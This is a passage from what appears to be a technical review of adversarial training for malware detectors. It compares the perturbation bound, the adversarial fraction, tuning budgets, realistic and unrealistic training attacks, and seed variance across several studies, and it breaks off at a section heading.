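PGD and JSMA also search differently, so a cleaner test of confidence would use only PGD and stop it at different levels of loss, keeping the bound and the number of changed features the same. Differences between the resulting models would then be much easier to attribute to confidence.

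### The adversarial fraction

The fraction changes the average that training minimises. Let $m$ be the share of malware in the training data and $a$ the adversarial fraction. If adversarial examples replace the malware they come from, the average loss is

$$(1-m)\,L_{\text{benign}} + m\big[(1-a)\,L_{\text{malware}} + a\,L_{\text{adversarial}}\big].$$

At $a = 100\%$ the model never trains on unaltered malware. Researchers can instead keep the originals and add the altered copies, which raises the total share of malware. With 10% malware, the two designs give the following mixtures:

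| Fraction | Design | Benign | Unaltered malware | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Replace | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | Add | 85.7% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 100% | Replace | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 100% | Add | 81.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Replacing the original malware samples with adversarial examples may make the model worse at detecting ordinary malware, as probably happened in the study of drift-adaptive Windows detectors. Adding adversarial copies alongside the originals almost doubles the share of malware at a fraction of 100%, which pushes the model towards the malware label even if it learns nothing from the altered features. Researchers could measure that effect by training a control model with unaltered duplicates in place of the adversarial examples. Bostani and colleagues define the fraction as the percentage of malware samples in each batch that they use for adversarial training,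 which fits either design.

The November 2025 version of Bostani and colleagues' paper covers ten adversarial fractions, from 10% to 100%. In their summary, robustness increased with the fraction for linear and non-linear models, with both attacks and both representations. The neural network lost little or no clean performance. The linear SVM on DREBIN features reached relative robustness gains above 60% with PGD, but its F1 score fell markedly. They recommend starting with a small fraction, raising it while watching both scores, and not using 100% for linear models.

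This experiment is better controlled than the one on the perturbation bound, but the number of adversarial examples rose along with their share of the training data, so it can't show which of the two helped.

Bostani and colleagues contrast this result with two 2023 studies, by Dyrmishi and colleagues and Lucas and colleagues, in which the number of adversarial examples had little influence. The findings conflict less than they seem to. According to Bostani and colleagues, Dyrmishi's team used adversarial retraining, and Lucas's team worked with detectors that read a program's raw bytes. In retraining, more examples may add little once the batch covers the old model's weaknesses, whereas the adversarial training in Rubik keeps exposing new ones.

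Podschwadt and Takabi recount an experiment in which retraining with more than 100 adversarial examples made a network more vulnerable. If the training data came from the original Drebin collection, which has about 5,560 malware samples, 100 examples are about 2% of that number. The smallest fraction Rubik tested is 10%. The retraining procedure is therefore a more likely cause of the harm than an excess of adversarial examples.

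Bostani and colleagues also suggest that a higher adversarial fraction can fix the weak robustness of non-linear models at large bounds. Their experiments can't confirm this, because they varied the fraction only at a bound of 50. Twenty bounds and ten fractions make 200 pairs, and the two experiments cover 29 of them for each combination and attack.

### Settings that papers seldom report

Every hardened model is also trained with a learning rate, a weight decay, a number of attack steps and a stopping rule. Malware studies rarely treat these settings as experimental factors, and many papers don't report them all.

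Weight decay penalises large weights and can change robustness without any adversarial examples. Suppose a linear detector gives a malicious app a score 2.9 points above the threshold. If the strongest benign-looking features have weights of −1.5, an attacker needs to add only two of them to evade detection. If weight decay spreads the same evidence over many features with weights of −0.3, the attacker needs ten. A team that uses stronger weight decay for the hardened model than for the vanilla one will credit adversarial training with the effects of both.

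Pang and colleagues showed in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset by more than 7%, enough to cancel the improvement claimed for many new methods.

Newer evidence supports this. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than 20 methods meant to reduce the computation adversarial training needs, and trained them with the same network, learning-rate schedule, weight decay and number of epochs. They also trained ordinary PGD with and without weight averaging, which uses a running average of the model's weights in place of the final ones. Averaging raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Results varied by less than 0.2 points between runs, so chance can't explain the gap.

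The use of averaging in PGD training determines whether the methods that need less compute appear to improve on it. At least 14 of them scored higher than PGD training without averaging, one by 0.01 points, but none of those 14 scored higher than PGD training with averaging.

Both image studies trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several of the same methods and tested them with AutoAttack, probably at the same perturbation bound. Their code, schedules and other settings differed. The table gives mean robust accuracy and standard deviation over three runs.

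| Method | Pan and Yao | Teymourian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4 | 44.0 ± 0.3 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6 | 42.5 ± 0.1 |
| NuAT | 50.1 ± 0.2 | 18.6 ± 19.2 |
| ELLE | 32.5 ± 25.3 | 40.3 ± 0.1 |

NuAT is the best of the four in one study and the worst in the other. The large standard deviations suggest that some runs collapsed completely. Training methods that use a single attack step are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist that step but loses nearly all resistance to multi-step attacks.

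The number of attack steps can matter more than the choice between two defences. Teymourian and colleagues tested networks trained with one, two or ten steps. They used a larger network for PathMNIST, a collection of images of colorectal tissue.

| Steps in training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | PathMNIST: clean | PathMNIST: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 0.0% | 56.4% | 1.3% |
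| 2 | 83.8% | 42.3% | 84.1% | 38.7% |
| 10 | 79.4% | 46.2% | 79.2% | 49.5% |

Increasing the number of steps from two to ten added 4 points on one dataset and 11 on the other. Batch size had a smaller effect. For N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD ranged from 46.0% to 48.7% across batch sizes from 32 to 512 and was highest at 128.

These figures may not carry over to malware, but they show that readers need the settings to interpret a result. Bostani and colleagues list a learning rate and weight decay for the decision tree, which they tuned with an automated search. For the neural network, they cite an earlier design but give no learning rate, number of epochs or number of PGD steps. For the SVM, they used a penalty of $C = 1$ with DREBIN features and $C = 4$ with RAMDA features. A higher $C$ means weaker weight decay, so the two SVMs differ in weight decay as well as features.

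Their vanilla and hardened models probably share most of these settings, which would make the comparison fair. But settings that suit ordinary training may not suit adversarial training, so the experiments could understate how well a hardened model performs when well tuned. This effect could also vary between classifiers, since the tree had its own search for settings.

Podschwadt and Takabi do give the learning rate and number of epochs for their undefended network, which they trained for 100 epochs. One of the defences was an ensemble of three models, and they trained each network in it for 200 epochs. On their small dataset, the ensemble missed 8.7% of unaltered malware and the undefended network missed 11.7%. The longer training may account for some of that difference.

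Released code can fill such gaps, but it doesn't show how many other settings a team tried. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. About 80% of the papers came with code, but the reviewers still name bias in the choice of settings as one of the field's main evaluation problems.

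### How much to tune the baselines

Developers usually spend weeks tuning a new method but may run each older method they compare it with only once. Researchers can deal with this imbalance in several ways, each with a weakness.

| Policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Use each baseline's published settings | They may suit only the data for which their developers chose them |
| Use the same settings for every method | The shared values may favour some methods |
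| Give every method the same search budget | Methods with many settings of their own get a thinner search |
| Tune the baselines harder than the new method | The new method may look worse than it is |

Pan and Yao use shared settings and argue that these give no method an advantage. The procedure treats the methods equally, but the results may still favour one, because a learning rate can suit one method and destabilise another. Shared malware features raise the same issue. Herzog and colleagues give most of their detectors the same 10,000 DREBIN features so that differences in feature selection can't explain the results, but some of those detectors originally used other inputs. DeepDrebin used all 545,333 features, and HCC used features selected by how much they varied between apps.

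Tuning the baselines harder than the new method is the most demanding policy for that method, and it makes a win the most convincing. Teymourian and colleagues say they came close to this. They used one fixed set of settings for their own method, SORA, which adjusts the size of its single attack step during training. For the baselines, they used published settings on familiar datasets and allowed adjustments on new ones. They report spending at least as much time tuning many of the baselines as tuning SORA.

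Their published searches for PathMNIST, however, cover 27 combinations of settings for SORA and between five and ten for each baseline. They also chose SORA's final settings on PathMNIST, because CIFAR-10 was too easy to show differences between them. The main PathMNIST comparison uses N-FGSM's default settings, which come from other data. Under PGD, N-FGSM had a robust accuracy of 18.8% and SORA 45.6%. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its robust accuracy to 37.1%, which cut the gap from 26.8 points to 8.5. The same change lowered N-FGSM's score on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%, so no single step size worked well on both datasets.

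TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, provides a better test because Teymourian and colleagues did not tune any method on it. N-FGSM was 0.4 to 1.8 points more robust than SORA there under AutoAttack, on all four types of convolutional network.

The claim about SORA's sensitivity still has merit. On PathMNIST, 21 of SORA's 27 combinations scored higher than the best of N-FGSM's seven, so a team with no time to tune would do better with SORA on that dataset. A comparison should make clear whether it is judging methods after a search or without one.

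The N-FGSM figures also show how much search size can matter. Trying one of the seven combinations at random would give an average robust accuracy of 15.8%. The best of three random tries would average 29.1%, and trying all seven gives 37.1%. A team that searches more than another can therefore gain about 20 points without having a better method.

### A fair protocol

A fair malware experiment could give every method, including vanilla training, the same 30 trials. Researchers would draw 30 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of epochs in advance and use them for all methods. They would vary a method's own settings, such as the adversarial fraction, within those trials rather than in an extra search. One trial for each method should use its published settings, so that no baseline does worse merely because the random draws missed them.

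Adversarial training is much slower than ordinary training, so it uses more computing time for the same number of trials. Researchers who care about computing time could fix the hours instead, but then a faster method gets more trials. Reporting the best validation score after 1, 5, 10 and 30 trials, together with the hours used, would let readers compare methods either way.

The rule for picking the winning trial matters as much as the number of trials. If a team picks the hardened model with the highest robust accuracy but the vanilla model with the highest F1 score, the measured gain includes the benefit of selecting for robustness, which only the hardened model received. The team could avoid this by reporting two vanilla baselines, one selected by F1 and one by robust accuracy on the validation attack. Comparing the hardened model with the first baseline shows what a company would gain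 by switching from an ordinary detector, while comparing it with the second isolates what the adversarial examples contributed.

A small factorial experiment on the perturbation bound and adversarial fraction would be more informative than a long series for each. Three bounds and three fractions make nine hardened models for each classifier and attack, fewer than the 29 in Rubik. Testing each model at all three bounds would separate the effect of the training bound from that of the test bound. It would also show whether a higher fraction helps neural networks when the bound is large.

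## Which adversarial examples to train on

After setting the perturbation bound, adversarial fraction and tuning budget, a team still has to choose an attack to generate its training examples. PGD and JSMA are fast, but many of the feature vectors they produce match no working program. Realistic attacks avoid this problem but are far slower. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on Windows malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while AIMED, which modifies the program itself, took 45 seconds.

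Researchers disagree about whether training examples have to be realizable. Some argue that a model trained on impossible programs uses capacity on regions no attacker can reach, and may misjudge real apps as a result. Others argue that the realizable examples within a perturbation bound are a subset of all the alterations within that bound, so a model that resisted every alteration would also resist the realistic ones. But in practice, PGD finds only some of the alterations, and they may not be the ones attackers use.

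### Why earlier studies disagree

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared realistic and unrealistic training examples in text classification, botnet traffic and Windows malware. Within each domain, every attack generated the same number of training examples. For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which alters characters, and the realistic one was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE, which keeps the traffic statistics consistent with one another. The table shows robust accuracy against the realistic attack.

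| Dataset | Test attack | Vanilla | Hardened with unrealistic examples | Hardened with realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Tweet Offensive | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris (botnet) | FENCE | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot (botnet) | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
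| Virut (botnet) | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |

On Windows malware, unrealistic examples gave little or no protection against AIMED.

In the text experiments, hardening with realistic examples worked better than hardening with unrealistic ones, even when the unrealistic attack was given more computing time. TextFooler, the realistic attack, takes almost five times as long per example as DeepWordBug. When Dyrmishi and colleagues used about four times as many DeepWordBug examples, robust accuracy still never reached the level achieved with TextFooler. But the two attacks also make different kinds of change. TextFooler may have worked better because it replaces words, as the test attack does, and not because its sentences are plausible. Hardening with nonsensical word replacements would separate these two explanations. Hardening with TextFooler also worked better against a second test attack,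 PWWS, but PWWS replaces words with synonyms too.

The botnet test was too easy to show a difference in robustness, since both kinds of training reached 100%. Unexpectedly, training with FENCE hurt clean performance more than training with PGD did. On Virut, FENCE lowered the clean AUC from 80.0% to 71.9%, while PGD lowered it only to 78.8%. PGD stopped as soon as it fooled the model, which is known to protect clean performance and may explain its advantage.

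Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that unrealistic examples help when they move a sample in the same direction as realistic ones and about as far. On Windows malware, the unrealistic attacks did neither. The botnet results support the claim about direction but not the one about size. PGD's changes pointed in nearly the same direction as FENCE's, but on Neris and Virut they were about a quarter of the size, and training on them still protected the model completely.

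*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) reached a different conclusion for malware classifiers that read a program's raw bytes. According to Bostani and colleagues, training on unrealistic attacks made these classifiers adequately robust but significantly lowered their clean performance. A summary of the same project, CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023), adds that training with weaker versions of a malware attack usually helped against the full version. In the best case, one attack's success rate fell from 90% to 5%. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies not aimed at the model's weaknesses, did not stop the attacks, so the benefit did not come simply from showing the classifier more variants of each program.

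A third study, by Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), examined Android malware in an extended version of the problem-space paper by Pierazzi and colleagues. According to Bostani and colleagues' summary of the results, detectors hardened with realizable examples resisted realistic attacks better than those hardened with unrealizable ones.

The studies differ in much more than their conclusions:

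| Study | Domain | What the classifier reads | Hardening | Test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Text | Sentences | Four adversarial epochs after one clean epoch | TextFooler, PWWS |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Botnet traffic | Traffic statistics | Adversarial training of a neural network | FENCE |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Windows malware | Features extracted from files | Adversarial retraining | AIMED |
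| Lucas and colleagues | Windows malware | Raw bytes | Adversarial training with several attacks | Attacks that modify programs |
| Cortellazzi and colleagues | Android malware | Features extracted from apps | Training on realizable or unrealizable examples | Realistic attacks |

The two studies of Windows malware contradict each other most directly, but they used different inputs, hardening methods and test attacks. Any of these differences could explain why unrealistic examples helped in only one of them.

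### Rubik's test of realism

Bostani and colleagues removed many of these differences by training models with PGD, JSMA and a realistic attack on the same apps, using the same bound and adversarial fraction. They then attacked every model with both PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid.

The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy training on a realistic attack added. In each pair, the first figure is the gain against the attack used in training, and the second is the gain against the other realistic attack.

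| Features | Classifier | Trained with PK-Greedy: same attack / other attack | Trained with EvadeDroid: same attack / other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Neural network | 63.6 / 0.3 | 17.7 / 0.0 |
| DREBIN | Linear SVM | 9.7 / 0.6 | 6.5 / 0.5 |
| DREBIN | Decision tree | 3.0 / 0.9 | 6.2 / 2.3 |
| RAMDA | Neural network | 63.2 / 31.0 | 84.8 / 86.0 |
| RAMDA | Linear SVM | 35.1 / 19.6 | 23.3 / 31.7 |
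| RAMDA | Decision tree | 60.1 / 21.3 | 41.7 / 62.2 |

On DREBIN features, the network trained with PK-Greedy resisted PK-Greedy well but gained almost nothing against EvadeDroid. Both attacks produce working malware, so training on realistic examples was not enough to make the protection transfer. At the same bound, training with JSMA added 59.3 points against PK-Greedy and 48.4 against EvadeDroid. A company that didn't know which attack to expect would do much better with JSMA, even though JSMA's examples need not correspond to real apps.

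On RAMDA features, the network trained with EvadeDroid was the most robust, and its protection transferred fully to PK-Greedy. Training with PGD or JSMA improved robustness by only 47 to 65 points at the same bound. The bound for this network was 90 features in the PK-Greedy column and 50 in the EvadeDroid column, which could explain part of the gap between the columns. That part is probably small, because the gains from PGD differed by less than two points between the two bounds.

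Across all 24 comparisons, the realistic attack hardened the model better than PGD in five and better than JSMA in 13. Four of the five wins over PGD were on neural networks, and the fifth was by 0.1 points. Whether the realistic attack hardens a model better thus depends on the features, the classifier and the unrealistic attack it is compared with.

Bostani and colleagues attribute the successes on RAMDA to training and test attacks changing many of the same features. RAMDA has only 379 features, so two attacks are likely to overlap. When there are 10,000 features, a training attack can keep changing the same small group and leave the rest unprotected. They also suggest that EvadeDroid's blind search covers more of a short feature vector than PK-Greedy's search, which keeps following the model's strongest signals.

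The realistic attacks did have a clear advantage in clean performance:

| Features | Classifier | Vanilla F1 | After PK-Greedy | After EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Neural network | 88.9 | 89.1 | 90.4 |
| DREBIN | Linear SVM | 86.1 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| DREBIN | Decision tree | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| RAMDA | Neural network | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| RAMDA | Linear SVM | 71.3 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
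| RAMDA | Decision tree | 79.5 | 77.5 | 78.6 |

No model trained on realistic examples lost more than 2 points of F1, whereas training on PGD examples lowered the linear SVM's F1 by up to 20 points. Some of these models kept their F1 scores partly because training barely changed how they behaved. For example, the SVM on DREBIN features lost at most one point of F1 but gained less than 10 points of robustness. The RAMDA network trained with EvadeDroid is better evidence for realistic examples, since it gained about 85 points of robustness against each attack and lost only half a point of F1.

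The amount of training may also have differed between realistic and unrealistic attacks. Bostani and colleagues report that a network hardened with PK-Greedy can take about 15 hours per epoch and that no model trained for more than 140 hours, which would allow about nine epochs. They don't state how many epochs the PGD and JSMA models trained for. If it was more than nine, those models learned from more adversarial examples.

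### The same modifications, chosen differently

In Rubik, the realistic and unrealistic attacks differ both in whether their examples are realizable and in how they search. McFadden and colleagues kept realism constant by hardening detectors with two attacks that choose from the same pieces of benign code. APG, their name for PK-Greedy, adds the pieces that contribute most to a benign classification, while REPLICANT learns by trial and error which pieces to add.

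In each of 15 hardening rounds, the team ran the attack against the current detector, added the resulting adversarial examples to the training set and retrained the detector. REPLICANT started each round with a new policy (its learned rule for choosing modifications) and contributed every successful example it found while learning, including early ones from when the policy was still poor. The table shows attack success after hardening, when attackers had full access to the detector and used malware from the following two years.

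| Detector | REPLICANT attack, after REPLICANT hardening | REPLICANT attack, after APG hardening | APG attack, after REPLICANT hardening | APG attack, after APG hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 86.9% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
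| HCC | 18.2% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 86.4% | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 62.4% | 16.3% | 35.6% |

On average, detectors hardened with REPLICANT resisted both attacks much better than those hardened with APG. The difference cannot be due to realizability, because every training example in both groups was realizable. The random forest hardened with APG stopped over 92% of APG's attacks but only 23% of REPLICANT's.

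The results differ widely between detectors. Under the APG attack, most of the advantage of training with REPLICANT comes from the linear SVM. Without it, the means would be 17.4% and 24.9%, a gap of 7.5 points instead of 19.3. DeepDrebin and HCC resisted APG slightly better after training with APG, though these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Under the REPLICANT attack, the gap is still 46 points without the SVM, so that result doesn't depend on one detector.

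APG's low success rates against hardened DRMD detectors may be partly due to resistance that DRMD had before hardening. In the earlier comparison with label-only access and a matching surrogate, APG evaded unhardened DRMD detectors only 25% of the time.

REPLICANT's protection cost more clean performance. In the first month after training, it lowered the average F1 score by 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for APG. The loss was concentrated in three detectors:

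| Detector | Vanilla F1 | After APG hardening | After REPLICANT hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 81.7 | 80.7 | 73.7 |
| SecSVM | 78.7 | 68.3 | 60.8 |
| Random forest | 83.3 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 81.3 | 80.1 |
| RAMDA | 80.9 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
| HCC | 82.3 | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 71.3 | 65.9 |

The other four detectors lost at most 1.5 points with REPLICANT, and DeepDrebin improved slightly. Rubik's finding that realistic examples hardly affect clean performance therefore does not hold for every realistic attack.

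### The linear SVM in both studies

In Rubik's experiments with realistic attacks, training a linear SVM on DREBIN features with PK-Greedy added 9.7 points against the same attack and 0.6 against EvadeDroid. On their own, these results might suggest that the classifier cannot learn to resist realistic attacks. McFadden and colleagues likewise found that APG still succeeded every time after 15 rounds of hardening against it.

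But training with REPLICANT cut the success of both attacks on the linear SVM to about 10%, though it also lowered F1 by 8 points. The failed experiments used the same representation and type of classifier, so the apparent limit of linear models was at least partly due to the greedy attack used in training.

Training against a greedy attack can fail to harden a linear model. Suppose a malicious app scores 3 points above the detection threshold, and 200 pieces of benign code each lower the score by slightly more than 1 point. The greedy attack adds the three strongest pieces, training removes their effect on the score, and the attack adds the next three in the following round. After 15 rounds, 45 pieces no longer lower the score but the other 155 still do, so the attack still succeeds easily. An attack that tries many combinations would expose the detector to most of the 200. The problem is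 worst for a linear model because a feature has the same weight in every app, so the greedy attack tends to choose the same pieces for each one.

The two studies also trained their models differently. Rubik generates new examples for each batch, and Bostani and colleagues expected linear models to forget earlier ones. McFadden and colleagues kept adding examples to the training set, so the SVM continued to train on those from earlier rounds. This may have helped training with REPLICANT succeed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the APG examples also stayed in the training set and the SVM trained on them remained defenceless.

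Bostani and colleagues advise against adversarial training for linear models unless the bound is small or the examples have low confidence. The REPLICANT result weakens that advice but does not overturn it, because a loss of 8 points of F1 is substantial and the random forest resisted both attacks better while losing only 1.5 points.

### Variety or number?

McFadden and colleagues attribute REPLICANT's advantage to the variety of its examples. This is plausible, but REPLICANT may also have produced more examples than APG. It generated about 52,000 unique examples over the 15 rounds, but there is no corresponding count for APG, so the effects of variety and number can't be separated.

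The number of adversarial examples also affects the balance between malware and benign apps. Hypercube has about 225,000 apps over four years. If they are spread evenly, half of one year's apps make a training set of about 28,000, of which 2,800 are malware. Unless the training procedure compensated for it, adding 52,000 adversarial examples would raise the share of malware from 10% to almost 70%. As with a high adversarial fraction, this would push the detector towards the malware label whatever the adversarial examples looked like. The F1 losses of the SVMs and DRMD fit this explanation, but false positive rates would be needed to confirm it.

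REPLICANT is also the stronger attack, so its examples may expose weaknesses that APG can't find. A good experiment would therefore have to separate number, variety, strength and class balance. One design starts with a large pool of REPLICANT examples and varies what the detector receives from it:

| Training examples | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 from REPLICANT | Reference |
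| A random 5,000, each repeated ten times | Whether the number of distinct examples matters |
| 5,000 that use only the 50 commonest pieces of code, each repeated ten times | Whether variety matters when the number is fixed |
| 50,000 successful examples from random modifications | Whether a learned strategy adds anything to variety |
| 50,000 unaltered copies of malware | How much comes from class balance alone |

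Every group contains 50,000 training examples, so the share of malware stays the same. The researchers would generate the pool against a fixed series of detectors, so that no group changed the examples in later rounds. If the random 5,000 worked nearly as well as the full pool but the 5,000 with little variety did not, McFadden and colleagues' explanation would be right.

The existing evidence tends to favour training on varied examples. In the text experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, using four times as many examples from the narrower attack brought no further benefit. They also measured the spread of each attack's examples by summing their distances from their centre in the model's internal representation. For positive film reviews, this sum was 72% higher for TextFooler than for DeepWordBug. But an attack that succeeds on more sentences gets a higher sum even if its examples are no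 more spread out. Averaging the distances would have avoided confounding number with variety again.

### Modifications absent from training

After a defender has finished training, real attackers can find new pieces of code to insert. To measure the effect, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using only half of the permitted modifications. They then attacked the detectors with the same half and gradually added the other half.

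| Hardened with | REPLICANT attack, same half of the modifications | REPLICANT attack, all modifications |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| APG | 49.5% | 96.1% |

When the attacker could use all the modifications, attacks succeeded 91.3% of the time against detectors hardened on half of them, compared with 9.9% against detectors hardened on the full set. The attacker had the same options in both cases, so the difference comes from the modifications used in training. REPLICANT's variety helped against those modifications but hardly at all against others.

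This result complicates the case for realistic examples. A realistic training attack can only use modifications the defender already knows. PGD and JSMA can change features that no known piece of code affects, so they might prepare a detector for modifications discovered later. McFadden and colleagues did not harden any detectors with PGD or JSMA, so this remains untested. Researchers could test it by hardening one detector with PGD and another with REPLICANT limited to half of the modifications, then attacking both with only the other half.

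The 91.3% figure applies to an attacker whose options have doubled since the detector was hardened. In practice, a defender could add new modifications to the next round of hardening as they appear.

### Malicious packages in the wild

Malware written by real attackers is another test of whether laboratory gains carry over. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) built a detector for malicious packages on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Their realistic attack obfuscates a package's code, disguising it without changing what it does. Their method is adversarial retraining on a single batch of examples, though they call it adversarial training.

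The laboratory dataset had 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign packages. With thresholds set to flag 1% of benign packages, the detector caught 95.3% of unaltered malicious packages but only 24.3% of attacked ones before hardening. After hardening, it caught 95.6% of unaltered malicious packages and 86.8% of attacked ones. Because the false positive rate was fixed, the improvement didn't come from flagging more benign packages. Montaruli and colleagues also generated new test examples against the hardened detector, so it had not seen them in training.

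However, the training and test examples used the same kinds of obfuscation, and only the malicious packages were obfuscated. The detector's inputs include counts of these obfuscation patterns, so it could score well by treating obfuscation as a sign of malice. Obfuscating some benign packages in training and testing would show how much it relied on this.

For a more realistic test, the team collected 122,398 releases from PyPI over 80 days in late 2024. Both detectors missed about 30% of the 354 malicious releases, so they did much worse than in the laboratory even without an optimised attack.

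| Malicious releases found | Vanilla | Hardened | Only vanilla found | Only hardened found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated | 59 | 65 | 1 | 7 |
| Plain | 183 | 181 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 242 | 246 | 8 | 12 |

Hardening helped with obfuscated packages, where the detectors disagreed on eight releases and the hardened one was right about seven. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Montaruli and colleagues warn that hardening may worsen detection of plain packages, but the seven-to-five split there could easily be due to chance.

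The overall gain is even less certain, because the team used the same releases to choose the adversarial fraction. They tried ten fractions and kept 20%, the only one that beat the vanilla detector. Detectors trained with the neighbouring fractions, 10% and 30%, found 223 and 226 malicious releases, compared with the vanilla detector's 242. This irregular pattern suggests that 20% did best partly by luck. The detector trained with 100% found only 146.

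The fractions differed in evasiveness as well as size, because the team ranked the adversarial packages by the model's maliciousness score and added the highest-scoring ones first. The attack tries to lower that score, so the small fractions contained the least evasive packages and the larger ones added more evasive ones. The collapse at 100% could come from the number of examples or from the most evasive ones. Training on random samples of each size would isolate the effect of the number.

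A later collection of 91,949 releases from spring 2025 is a fairer test, because the team had already chosen the fraction. They trained detectors with and without the 2024 releases, so the comparison is also a small factorial experiment. The table shows how many of the 216 malicious releases each detector found.

| Training data | Vanilla | Hardened | Effect of hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory dataset | 147 | 153 | +6 |
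| Laboratory dataset and 2024 releases | 167 | 180 | +13 |
| Effect of adding the 2024 releases | +20 | +27 | |

Hardening increased detections with both training sets, though the gain of 13 is less likely to be due to chance than the gain of six. Adding the 2024 releases increased detections by an average of 23.5, compared with 9.5 for hardening. Those releases made the training data both larger and more similar to the test packages, so the experiment can't separate the effects of volume and distribution.

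## Random variation and limited compute

Training uses random numbers, so two runs with the same apps and settings can produce detectors of different robustness. The random seed, which starts a program's random number generator, determines these numbers. With limited compute, a team that repeats each run more often can test fewer settings. Bostani and colleagues trained about 1,000 models with almost no repetition, while McFadden and colleagues trained each of their hardened detectors 20 times.

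### Where chance enters

Neural network training starts from random weights and goes through the training apps in a random order. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off random units during training. The attacks add randomness too. PGD often starts from a random point near the original sample, EvadeDroid picks its modifications at random, and REPLICANT learns by trial and error. The training apps are also a sample, and another draw from the same archive would give a slightly different detector.

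*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) measured several of these sources separately for ordinary training. Redrawing the training data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the sample order. A team that varies only the initial weights may therefore underestimate how much its results depend on chance.

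One seed often controls several sources of random variation at once. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) instead used a factorial design, with separate seeds for initial weights and sample order and a model trained for every combination. A malware team could add a third seed for the attack used in training.

### How much hardened models vary

In image research, adversarially trained models often vary little between runs. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.15 points in robust accuracy over five runs. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) limits the number of pixels an attack may change, much as malware studies limit the number of features. Its standard deviations over three runs were 0.2 to 0.7 points.

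Other networks vary far more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits that differed only in their seeds. They measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no alteration within the bound changes the answer. The standard deviation was 0.057 points for accuracy and 28.9 points for certified robustness.

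That contrast comes partly from the experiment's design. Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together. Average certified robustness fell from 82% to 22% as the bound rose from 0.006 to 0.008, and the figure of 28.9 comes from the middle of this steep drop, where small differences between networks change the score a lot. The networks also had no adversarial training. Still, the result shows that similar clean performance does not guarantee similar robustness.

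The best evidence for malware comes from McFadden and colleagues, who report 95% confidence intervals over ten seeds. If they calculated these in the usual way, the half-width of each interval is about 0.72 times the standard deviation $s$ between seeds:

$$\frac{2.26\,s}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.72\,s$$

The table applies this to detectors hardened with APG and attacked by the full-access version of REPLICANT.

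| Detector | Mean attack success | 95% interval | Implied standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 99.9% | ±0.1 | 0.1 |
| DRMD | 86.4% | ±1.2 | 1.7 |
| Random forest | 77.4% | ±1.9 | 2.7 |
| DeepDrebin | 12.1% | ±2.8 | 3.9 |
| SecSVM | 48.4% | ±4.2 | 5.9 |
| HCC | 25.7% | ±4.5 | 6.3 |
| RAMDA | 86.9% | ±6.3 | 8.8 |

Each seed changed the initial weights, the attack's training, the training apps and the test malware, so these figures combine all the main sources of random variation. They also average over two training years, so a single run would probably vary more. For RAMDA, a published result based on one trained model could easily be 10 points away from the average.

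### One seed or ten

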